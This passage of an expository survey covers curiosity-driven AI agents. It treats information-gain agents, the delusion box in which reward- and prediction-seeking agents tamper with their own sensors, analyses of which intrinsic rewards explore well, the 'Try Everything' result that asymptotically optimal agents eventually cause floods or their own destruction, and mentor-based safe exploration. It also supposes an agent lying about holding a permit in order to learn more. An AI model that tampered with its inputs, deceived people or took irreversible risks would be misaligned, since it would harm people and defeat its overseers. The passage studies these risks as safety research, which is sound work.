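For the first toss of a coin from the drawer, the two parts are 0.19 bits and 0.81 bits. Further tosses use up the first part but never the second, so an entropy-seeking agent has no reason to stop tossing. This is the noisy-TV problem again. Orseau told Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

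### Predicting the results of actions never taken

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) removed the part due to chance. Their agent maximises expected information gain, as defined in the previous section, over any countable set of worlds, including ones with randomness. They prove that it does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. They also show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

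An ordinary Bayesian agent has a weaker guarantee. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a proof that such an agent eventually learns the value of the policy it follows. The agent may remain wrong about everything else, as AIXI can.

Seeking information closes this gap, for a reason that is easiest to see when the prior has finite entropy. An agent can't expect to gain more information than it lacks, so its expected gains over all time add up to at most the entropy of its prior. For the drawer of coins, that is 1 bit, however many tosses the agent makes. The gains still to come must therefore shrink towards zero. If the agent still expected to learn a lot from some untried action, it would take that action. So it eventually expects to learn little from any plan, which means that the hypotheses it still finds probable predict nearly the same results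 for every plan. If all of them imply that a red button rings a bell, the agent has no reason to press the button, and it predicts the bell correctly anyway.

Knowledge of this kind is also useful to agents with other goals. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds a knowledge-seeking component to AIXI. According to Leike and Hutter, BayesExp's results converge, on average over time, to the best possible in every computable world, including worlds with randomness, while AIXI has no such guarantee.

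No real computer could run any of these agents. Leike and Hutter show that a program could approximate a knowledge-seeking agent with a finite lifetime, but only in a weak sense. The program keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on a nearly optimal one, but there is no general way to tell when it has done so.

### The delusion box

Even an ideal agent learns from its sensors, and a sufficiently capable agent might find a way to tamper with them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what different ideal agents would do if they could. They imagined a device called a delusion box between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent sends the box a program that turns the world's real output into what the agent observes. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with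 one that shows anything at all. The box stands for any way an agent might tamper with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a robot's reward.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that form beliefs in the same way and differ only in their goals.

The reward-seeking agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the box can turn every reward into a 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. So the agent will use the box once P is above 1 / (2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. The agent only has to falsify the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world as it is.

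The goal-seeking agent scores 1 for reaching its goal, halved for every step it takes. Only its observations determine whether it has reached the goal. If the real goal is ten steps away and the box can show the agent a success in one step, the box is worth trying as soon as P is above 1/512. While the agent uses the box this way, it can't observe the world, because it has to replace its real observations with ones that count as success.

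The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box to produce a sequence of observations that it can predict perfectly, even though its reward of 1 point per correct prediction sounds like a reward for true beliefs. While learning how the real world works, it would make roughly as many errors as the number of bits needed to pick out that world from the prior. If the prior of the true world were 2<sup>−1000</sup>, that would be about a thousand errors. If all the worlds with a delusion box had a combined prior of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the agent would make only about twenty errors before becoming convinced that it had a box. It can then avoid further errors by shutting out the real world, whose observations might surprise it.

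An agent rewarded for correct predictions therefore has a reason to blind itself. Its reward depends on which questions it faces as well as how it answers them, and the box lets it choose trivial ones. It can then predict everything correctly while knowing almost nothing. The historian who never asks for the ledger protects her record in much the same way.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite goal, because it learns most when its predictions fail. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently. Programming the box lets the agent refute, at most, the hypotheses in which there is no box. To narrow down the rest, it has to observe the real world, which it can't do while the box falsifies its observations. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that an agent can't give itself new knowledge through the box, since "it already knows what it would introduce". He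 thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

Ring and Orseau present these conclusions mostly as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. They assume that the agent already considers a delusion box probable enough. Their statement about knowledge-seeking covers a version of the agent that knows the true world when it plans. Even this version may occasionally use the box, presumably to find out how it works. They expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't prove it.

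The knowledge-seeking agent in their paper also has the 2011 goal, so it could still get stuck observing a source of real noise. Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that one could call this a form of self-delusion. The 2013 agent does not have that weakness, but the argument about the box still requires the agent to remember what it told the box to do. In another paper, Orseau and Ring considered worlds that can rewrite an agent's memory, and Orseau said that an agent would generally find such changes difficult to notice. An agent that forgot a fact could learn it again and collect the reward a second time.

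### An alarm that may never ring

The guarantee that Orseau and colleagues proved in 2013 covers only what the agent can still do from the point it has reached, not opportunities it has already lost. If a door locks behind the agent, the agent can learn to predict everything on its own side and never find out what was on the other. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett therefore compare whole policies from the agent's first action onward, asking whether the policy that maximises a given intrinsic reward also collects the best evidence available.

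Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine does not reveal this, but its display stays on, showing a digit that the agent controls with buttons and a colour that changes at random. In both modes, display steps then alternate with alarm steps, at which the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing.

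The agent knows exactly how the display works, including its random colours, so it can't learn anything from the display. It does not know whether the alarm will ring, or when. It assigns 50% probability to "never", 25% to the first alarm step, 12.5% to the second, and so on, for a total entropy of 2 bits.

To judge the two modes without relying on any reward, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the record from one policy could replace the record from another. Suppose someone has an agent's complete record of actions and observations but doesn't know which world it comes from. They may transform it by any fixed procedure, including a random one, to imitate the record that a different policy would have produced in the same world. The error is

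error = min over procedures G of [ max over worlds Q of d( G(E<sub>Q</sub>), T<sub>Q</sub> ) ]

Here E<sub>Q</sub> is the distribution of the records collected in world Q, and T<sub>Q</sub> is the distribution of the records to be imitated. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The formula evaluates the best procedure in the world where it does worst.

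One policy explores at least as well as another if, for records of any finite length, letting the first policy collect evidence for long enough makes this error as small as desired. It explores strictly better if the second policy does not also explore at least as well as the first.

By this standard, inspecting is strictly better than playing. Anyone with an inspecting agent's record can produce a playing agent's record by copying the alarm observations and generating the display's part, because the rule for the colours is known and the button presses follow the playing agent's policy. Converting a playing agent's record into an inspecting agent's would require working out the startup answer. After any finite period of silence, a playing agent's record looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any procedure must therefore give the same mixture of answers in both cases, so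 it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s) / 2, however long the silence lasts.

### Why most of the rewards favour the display

Viteri and colleagues work out which policies maximise each reward exactly, so difficulties in learning play no part in the results. For surprise and information gain, their formulas give these expected rewards, in bits:

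| Step | Surprise, inspecting | Surprise, playing | Information gain, inspecting | Information gain, playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm step | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alarm step | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| All steps, without discounting | 3 | unlimited | 2 | 2 |

A surprise-seeking agent always chooses to play, whatever its discount factor. At startup, the answer about the alarm is exactly as surprising as a random digit and colour, so the agent gets no extra reward for inspecting. Afterwards, the display's colours give it 1 bit of reward at every display step. The alarm steps are also more surprising to an agent that doesn't have the answer, so not inspecting earlier increases its reward at those steps too.

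The count bonus leads to the same choice for a different reason. In the version that Viteri and colleagues test, the agent counts how often it has seen each of four possible observations. An inspecting agent sees almost only zeros after startup, so its bonus soon becomes small, while the display keeps producing more varied observations. Over 100 steps, inspecting earns at most 22 in total, while an agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons earns at least 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of at least 64 steps, every policy with the highest total skips inspection. If the run has no end, every policy's total is infinite, so the policies can't be ranked by their totals.

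Empowerment measures influence, and the buttons influence only the display. In play mode, the agent can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment at each display step. In inspection mode, it can't influence anything it will observe. The agent therefore chooses play mode whether it maximises a discounted total or the long-run average, just as it would stay at the lamp in the room with three devices.

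An agent that maximizes discounted information gain will inspect. Both modes eventually yield 2 bits, but inspecting always yields them sooner, and discounting makes early bits worth more. At a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting is worth 1.68 bits and playing about 1.27, and the agent prefers inspecting at every discount factor below 1. If the agent instead maximizes its total information gain over unlimited time without discounting, every policy scores exactly 2 bits, so it has no reason to prefer inspecting.

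This tie arises because a playing agent's uncertainty disappears on average. After ten silent alarm steps, it is 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. It will be wrong only if the alarm has an unusually long delay, and the agent gave all such worlds a combined prior of less than one in a thousand. Viteri and colleagues' standard is based on the worst world, so it counts this as a permanent error of one half. Someone who trusts the agent's prior could reasonably reply that playing mostly delays knowledge here and destroys very little of it.

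That reply does not solve the problem with the surprise reward. Suppose the alarm were also hidden in play mode, so that a playing agent never learned anything about it. A surprise-seeking agent would still choose to play, because it would get 1 bit at every display step, which is more than the 0.50, 0.25 and smaller amounts that an inspecting agent gets from the alarm.

Viteri and colleagues also construct small worlds in which agents with other curiosity rewards do permanently lose evidence. One such reward encourages the agent to spread its time evenly over all states. In their example, the agent can take a test that sends it to one of two rooms, depending on which of two worlds it is in. It can instead make a random move, which sends it to either room with equal probability and so reveals nothing about the world. Neither room has an exit, so the agent can't take the test later. The random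 move spreads the agent's expected visits more evenly, so an agent with this reward always chooses it over the test.

Schmidhuber's later work replaced the fall in prediction error with compression progress, a reward for finding shorter descriptions of everything the agent has observed. Viteri and colleagues show that this reward can also fail. In their example, one of two buttons reveals a fact about the world and the other shows the result of a coin toss. The first bit shown then repeats forever. The fact is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, so the two buttons produce records that look alike, and a compressor given only the record can't distinguish the fact from the coin toss. For at least one way of assigning the buttons, a policy with the highest possible score therefore presses the coin-toss button. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens if the compressor is also given the set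 of possible worlds.

### Four facts at once or three in turn

Information gain is only one way to measure how far beliefs have moved. Orseau and colleagues' 2013 paper also defined rewards based on other distances. The simplest, the absolute reward, adds up the change in every hypothesis's probability:

reward = sum over all θ of | p(θ | h, o′) − p(θ | h) |

This reward works very well in the alarm example, where the agent inspects even without discounting. Viteri and colleagues found a second example, in which it fails. The example has sixteen equally probable worlds, one for each combination of four yes-or-no facts. At startup, the agent again makes a permanent choice between two actions. One reveals all four facts at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and leaves the fourth hidden forever.

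If the agent learns all four facts at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen worlds lose 1/16 each, another 15/16 in total, so the absolute reward is 1.88. If it learns a single fact, eight worlds' probabilities double and the other eight fall to zero, for a total change of 1. The second and third facts also earn 1 each, so the slower action, which learns only three facts one at a time, earns 3. The table gives undiscounted totals for four such rewards. The squared reward sums the squared changes in the probabilities, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in their square roots.

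| Reward | All four facts at once | Three facts in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Squared | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

An agent with the absolute or Hellinger reward chooses to learn less at every discount factor of 0.9 or higher. These rewards measure how far the agent's beliefs move at each step, and several small moves can add up to more than one direct move to the same beliefs. Expected information gain depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the start and end, so learning three facts is worth 3 bits however many steps it takes.

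### When more knowledge always scores higher

Viteri and colleagues prove a general result for worlds like the sixteen above, assuming that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and that the agent gives every world a prior above zero. If one policy explores strictly better than another, its total undiscounted expected information gain is strictly higher. If some policy can reproduce the records of all others, the policies with the highest score are exactly the ones that can do this. The theorem also holds for the squared reward, and for any other reward that adds up the changes in a continuous and strictly convex function of the agent's probabilities. A function is strictly convex if its average value at two different sets of beliefs is always higher than its value at the beliefs halfway between them, so evidence that can change the agent's beliefs always raises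 the expected score.

The theorem requires a finite number of worlds so that a small average error guarantees a small error in every world. With sixteen equally probable worlds, an average error of 0.001 allows an error of at most 0.016 in any single world. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller priors, so the average error can approach zero while the error in some world with a long delay remains one half.

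The theorem also applies to undiscounted totals. Discounting breaks the tie on the alarm, but it can make an agent learn less in other cases. Suppose an agent must choose between 1 bit now and 2 bits, including the same one, ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later bits are worth 0.70, so the agent takes the single bit and never learns the other. Therefore, no single way of weighting future information gain is right in all worlds.

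For infinite sets of worlds, Viteri and colleagues define a score directly from their standard. They list enough possible experiments to approximate every finite experiment, then subtract from 1 a weighted sum of the errors a policy leaves in reproducing them. This score rises with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds, but it is of little use to an engineer as it stands because it depends on the choice of weights and no algorithm can calculate it for every policy.

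The proof of this last point uses two worlds that differ in one hidden bit. A policy runs some computer program in the background, a little further at each step, and reveals the bit only if the program stops. The policy scores as well as one that reveals the bit at once if the program stops, and no better than one that waits forever if it doesn't. An algorithm that could calculate the score of every policy could therefore determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

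A better score also can't give an agent opportunities that its world doesn't offer. In another of their examples, the agent's first action reveals one of two hidden bits and makes the other inaccessible. Every policy therefore has some experiment it can't reproduce, and no policy is strictly better than another.

Numerical tests of the new approach gave mixed results. Viteri and colleagues calculated the best three-step policies for 22 small sets of worlds and checked how well the resulting evidence could reproduce four-step experiments. Policies that minimised the average reproduction error had a smaller worst-case error than the squared reward's policies in 18 sets, with two ties and two losses. But they designed the analysis after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark with a pass mark fixed in advance produced no wins. They say they have not established that the new approach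 is broadly superior. They also disclose that AI assistants contributed throughout the project, including to the proofs, and they supply computer-checkable versions of some proofs. Their results do not show that a learning algorithm would find these policies.

### A false prior and a false report

All the guarantees for information-seeking agents assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. For example, the convergence result that *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) uses requires the true environment to have a prior above zero. The coin in the drawer shows what can happen when this assumption fails. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only 75% and 25% possible. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the agent favors the false 75% hypothesis by about 3.5 billion to one. It expects to learn almost nothing from more tosses,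 so it has no reason to continue.

The agent's own record would contain evidence that its hypotheses are wrong, because the average surprise per toss is about 1.05 bits, whereas it would be 0.81 if the coin really landed heads 75% of the time. But information gain only measures how much the agent's beliefs shift among the hypotheses it already has, so it does not reward the agent for noticing that none of them fits. AIXI's prior avoids this problem in computable worlds by including all of them, but it is impossible to compute, so a program that can run has to use a narrower set of hypotheses.

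Even the full set leaves out the agent itself, because the usual theory places the agent's mind outside the world it studies, as Orseau pointed out to Muehlhauser. A real agent's program runs on a computer that is part of that world, where people or accidents can change it.

The theory also gives the agent no reason to be honest. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, because it would not deceive itself. Their argument covers only what the agent does to its own observations, not what it tells others. The agent may even learn more by making a false statement. For example, if a librarian would open a locked archive only for someone with a permit, an agent without one would expect to learn more by claiming to have one.

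## What unlimited exploration would cost

The agents in the last section risked losing little except information. A robot exploring a real building can also fall down the stairs, and a program that runs a dam can flood a town. How much such a machine can safely explore depends mostly on which of its mistakes it could undo.

### When every mistake can be undone

The agent in the column of cells could recover from reaching the wrong end, because the run then stopped and a new one started in the middle. Much of reinforcement learning theory also lets the agent recover, because it assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that from any state a suitable policy will reach any other state with probability 1. In such an environment, an agent that tries every action everywhere loses time and reward, but it can always recover.

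A trap is a set of states that the agent can enter but not leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates how traps affect learning with a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It would choose the same way if the two actions were swapped, so in at least one of the two versions it chooses wrongly at least half the time, and it can't undo the mistake. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee high reward in every world that might contain traps.

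Plaut and colleagues list the usual ways around the problem. Researchers periodically return the agent to its starting point, assume it can always get back by itself, or judge it only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell counts as a success by that last standard, because all its actions there are equally bad.

### Optimal in the end, in every world

Asymptotic optimality is one of these forgiving standards. It is still strict enough to ruin an agent that meets it, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They define the value of a policy as the discounted average of its future rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

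value of the best policy from here − value of the agent's policy from here → 0

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time go to zero, so the agent may still have lapses if they become rare enough. Suppose one button gives a reward two times in three and another one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pressing the worse button must shrink to zero, while a weakly optimal agent only needs the worse button's share of all its presses to shrink to zero.

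The standard is lenient because it applies only "from here", but demanding because it covers "every computable environment". These include worlds whose rules change on a certain date or after someone has done a certain thing seventeen times, and no finite record can rule them all out. Simple exploration rules fail in such worlds. Suppose an agent takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t, and some effect appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to only one over an infinite run.

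Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that meet the standard. The Thompson sampling agent and BayesExp are both weakly optimal. The Thompson sampling agent draws one world at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that world were the true one, and then draws again. BayesExp, which adds knowledge-seeking to AIXI, works out which plan would teach it most and follows that plan for a while whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold that falls over time.

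The third agent, Inq, described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is strongly optimal provided that it does not become more and more farsighted. At each step Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, including ones it could have started earlier. Each expedition is the plan that would bring the most information within its number of steps. The more information Inq expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next action. Inq has to choose randomly because no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all these worlds.

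### Why such an agent has to try everything

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and earns an average reward of 0.7 for the electricity it produces. It has opened every gate at once three times when the reservoir was full, with poor results each time, so it would be better off not trying this again.

But there is another computable world that has behaved identically so far, except that the fourth opening brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the program never opens the gates again, its value in that world stays at 0.7 while the best policy's value is 1. The gap never closes, so the program is not asymptotically optimal. To keep its guarantee, it has to open the gates a fourth time. If that also goes badly, there is a world in which the fifth opening brings the endless reward, and so on.

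Cohen and colleagues call the general result the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers any kind of situation that a program could recognise and that keeps coming up, and any computable way of acting for a fixed number of steps. A strongly optimal agent will act in that way from that situation infinitely often, with probability 1.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal value, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If the dam program were already going to earn almost 1 at every step, it would lose almost no reward by ignoring the fourth opening, and the argument would fail. The assumption is fairly mild, because it allows occasional maximal rewards. The three agents above would be in danger even if it were false, because the way they explore makes them try everything anyway.

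The main theorem follows in one more step. Suppose each opening with a full reservoir has at least a 1% chance of flooding the town below. The chance that the town is still dry after n openings is at most 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 37% after a hundred openings and about 0.004% after a thousand. Since the openings never stop, this chance goes to zero. The theorem extends this reasoning to any event, showing that with probability 1 it either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some point on the agent no longer keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since it applies only if the opportunities make up a lasting share of all the agent's steps.

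### Destruction and other events

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's own destruction. A curious agent of this kind ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. It would change nothing for a chess program, which could never destroy itself anyway. But an advanced agent in the real world, like a person, would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer harm itself. Cohen and colleagues compare this with psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that patients can harm themselves even with a pen.

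The event can also be harm to other people. Either the town floods, or the dam program stops getting chances to flood it, perhaps because the operators disconnect the gates. The program can cause a flood without having that as a goal or misjudging the risk. It can assign a probability close to 1 that opening the gates will end badly and still have to open them, because its guarantee requires it to test the unlikely alternative eventually.

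The theorem covers only events that someone could identify from the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, so it doesn't cover a harm that leaves no trace in that record. It also gives no timescale, so it would still hold if the openings became so rare that none was likely in the next thousand years.

### Agents that the theorem does not cover

Cohen and colleagues claim too much when they write that their results apply to any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. By their own account, AIXI rules out no computable environment, but it has no guarantee of asymptotic optimality and may stop exploring.

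They give the example of a simpler Bayesian agent with two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 50% to the second button never giving a reward and 25% to it giving one from the start, and spreads the remaining 25% over all later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing the safe button is worth 0.5, while trying the other button once at the start is worth 0.5875, so exploring makes sense. If the agent tries that button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 99%, another try is worth at most 0.46, and the agent permanently stops trying it. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep pressing it forever.

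Cohen and colleagues find the Bayesian agent's behaviour reasonable, but if the button starts giving reward at step 5,000, the agent will never learn this. The agent's prior also determines how much it explores. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI may avoid traps or walk into them depending on its prior. For example, an agent that initially assigns 99% probability to every neighbouring cell being a trap may never move, and so never learn that it was wrong.

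Knowledge of the world removes much of the need to explore. Engineers who understand rivers could exclude from the dam program's hypotheses every world in which a fourth opening brings endless reward, and require the program to succeed only in the remaining worlds. The program would then have no reason under the lemma to open the gates. But if the engineers exclude the true world, the program may never detect the error, as with the badly chosen coin hypotheses earlier.

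The theorem also does not directly apply to the practical curiosity rewards described earlier, such as random network distillation, because they have no guarantee that covers all computable worlds. A program with such a reward might stop exploring too early, or it might fall into a trap soon after it starts.

### Whether a knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps

All this seems to contradict the 2013 claim by Orseau and colleagues that their information-gain agent avoids inescapable traps. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau described a trap as a place where every observation is the same whatever the agent does. A prediction-seeking agent might enter one for the same reason it would use a delusion box. The information-gain agent would learn nothing there, so it assigns no value to entering.

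Both results can hold, since the two kinds of agent have different goals. The "Try Everything" lemma depends on a possible world that gives the maximal reward forever. An agent can't expect to gain more bits of information than the entropy of its prior, whereas reward has no such limit. A remote possibility accounts for at most a few of those bits, and the agent can weigh them against what it would lose in a trap. Leike and Hutter describe the information-gain agent as strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable worlds, but this must refer to gathering information, because the agent does not pursue reward.

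Orseau's explanation works best for traps that the agent already recognises. Suppose an agent has 10 bits left to learn in a building, which also has an unmarked hatch. The hatch is equally likely to lead to an empty room or to a pit with no way out. The agent learns 1 bit by going through it and finding out which. If it goes through the hatch first, it has a 50% chance of losing access to the other 10 bits, so it expects to learn 6 bits in total. If it leaves the hatch until last, it expects to learn 11. An agent with unlimited patience therefore studies the whole building and then goes through the hatch, because by then it has nothing else to learn.

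The hatch also shows how Inq can get into trouble although it uses the same measure of information. A one-step expedition counts only what the agent learns in that step. If studying a room yields half a bit per step, the hatch scores higher with 1 bit, because the 10 bits the agent would lose by falling come after the plan ends. Longer expeditions count more of that loss, but Inq gives some chance to expeditions of every length. An information-gain agent with only one step left to live would also choose the hatch.

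An agent that avoids traps can still harm others. The dam program could flood a town without entering a trap in Orseau's sense, because its gauges would keep giving it new readings.

### A bonus that fades and a limited stock of information

The simplest way to limit a curiosity drive is to let it fade. Designers can reduce the weight on the intrinsic reward over time, or choose a reward such as information gain, which Caron and colleagues prove disappears by itself once the agent is certain enough about how its environment behaves.

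If the weight on the exploration bonus falls on a schedule, the agent misses whatever it has not discovered by the time the weight is small. A bonus that shrinks as the agent learns avoids this problem, but it is largest at the start, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous, so it offers no protection against a fatal first mistake.

Limiting how much an agent can learn also does not necessarily limit how many times it explores. Inq's prior has finite entropy by design, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. But a probability can go to zero and still produce infinitely many explorations, as 1/t does. The theorem still applies to Inq.

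A change to BayesExp could turn the finite stock into a real limit. Its threshold for exploring falls over time. If the designers instead fixed the threshold at 0.1 bits, an agent whose prior has an entropy of 10 bits could expect to explore in at most 100 bursts before stopping, since each burst would have to yield at least 0.1 bits on average. Any of those bursts could still be fatal, and the agent would lose its guarantee of optimality, because it would leave unexplored anything expected to yield less than 0.1 bits, even if it led to a great reward.

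### Taking the bonus back

Another proposal leaves the agent curious during training but makes sure that its curiosity does not change what it finally prefers to do. It builds on the rule for harmless hints mentioned at the beginning, which researchers call potential-based reward shaping:

extra reward = discount factor × rating of the new state − rating of the old state

The agent loses whatever it gained by moving to a higher-rated state when it moves back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Intrinsic rewards don't generally have this form, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so they may change which policy is best. In the column of cells, a first-visit bonus with a badly chosen weight changed the best policy.

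Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert intrinsic rewards into a form that doesn't change which policy is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains in simple terms that, at the last step of a run, the method subtracts all the intrinsic reward the agent has collected. If the agent earned 0.1 for each of three new cells, the last step carries a penalty of 0.3. With discounting, the penalty has to be larger because it comes later than the bonuses. Every policy then earns the same total as it would have without intrinsic rewards. In two small test worlds, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, Forbes and colleagues found that the conversion kept the agent from settling on a poor policy and could speed up training.

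The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not what the agent does while learning. An agent that fell off a real cliff during training would still collect a bonus for reaching a new place. The method also needs runs that end, and usually someone then returns the agent to the start, which is one of the assumptions that make mistakes recoverable. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the conversion to arbitrary intrinsic rewards, but likewise guarantees only that an agent can't exploit the bonus once it has reached an optimal policy. Training an agent to value knowledge for its own sake would require a different method, because the conversion is designed to cancel that value.

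### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent should not do dangerous exploring itself. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor whenever it would otherwise explore. The mentor can be a person or another program. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but its actions have to be safe. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

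Mentee decides at random whether to defer, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the world and about the mentor's habits:

probability = sum over m and k of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] × min( 1, η × V(m, k) / m )

V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expects to gain from following the mentor for m steps, counted from k steps ago, and η is a constant. For each m, k runs from 0 to m − 1. The weights add up to one, with half on single steps, a sixth on two-step stretches and a twelfth on three-step stretches. Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, as long as Mentee's effective planning horizon stays bounded, the value of its policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run.

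Mentee's test environment was a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. An agent that entered ten such cells blindly would avoid every trap about one time in nine. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Since none of them had a mentor, the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of a well-informed mentor than for Mentee's way of asking for help.

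A drawback of this arrangement is that Mentee may never discover anything the mentor never tries. Mentee is also not completely safe. Cohen and colleagues say it might generalise badly from what it has seen and reach a destructive state while pursuing reward. The guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so an agent that has ruined its own prospects can still satisfy it.

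Plaut and colleagues remove this last weakness by comparing the agent with a mentor who has the same starting point. They build on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), where the agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding disaster at each step. The product matters because small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. In the later work, the agent asks for help whenever its situation is too unlike anything it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, without resets and even where errors are irreversible.

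The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Even so, the guarantee can take extremely long to become useful. Reducing the proven limit on the average shortfall to a tenth requires 10,000 times as many steps if one number describes a situation, and 10<sup>22</sup> times as many if it takes ten numbers. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be much easier.

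Ebtekar and Cohen go further and make novelty unattractive to the agent. In their design, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, a very large loss. After a long spell of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent's routine gives a reward of 0.9. A new scheme that would otherwise give 1 is then not worth trying if the agent thinks its chance of causing the loss is more than about 1 in 10,000. If the agent expects a value of −1 or less from even its best plan, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them.

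Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that when an event that a short computer program could recognise happens for the first time, a mentor, not the agent's own planning, will have caused it. This guarantee doesn't cover more complicated dangers. The mentors also have to stay involved for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, the random takeovers alone would leave them in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

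### Curiosity within a safety budget

Some recent methods let an agent explore for an intrinsic reward but stop it before it does too much harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good at the task. In addition to the task reward, the agent gets an intrinsic reward for going where its models of the world disagree, as in the disagreement method. Before each action, the program adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic forecast of further harm if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the total would reach a fixed limit, the cautious policy takes over at once.

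Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training run, and that the agent's performance approaches the best possible within that limit. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the world changes smoothly as the agent's actions change, and that the models' uncertainty is realistic. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout.

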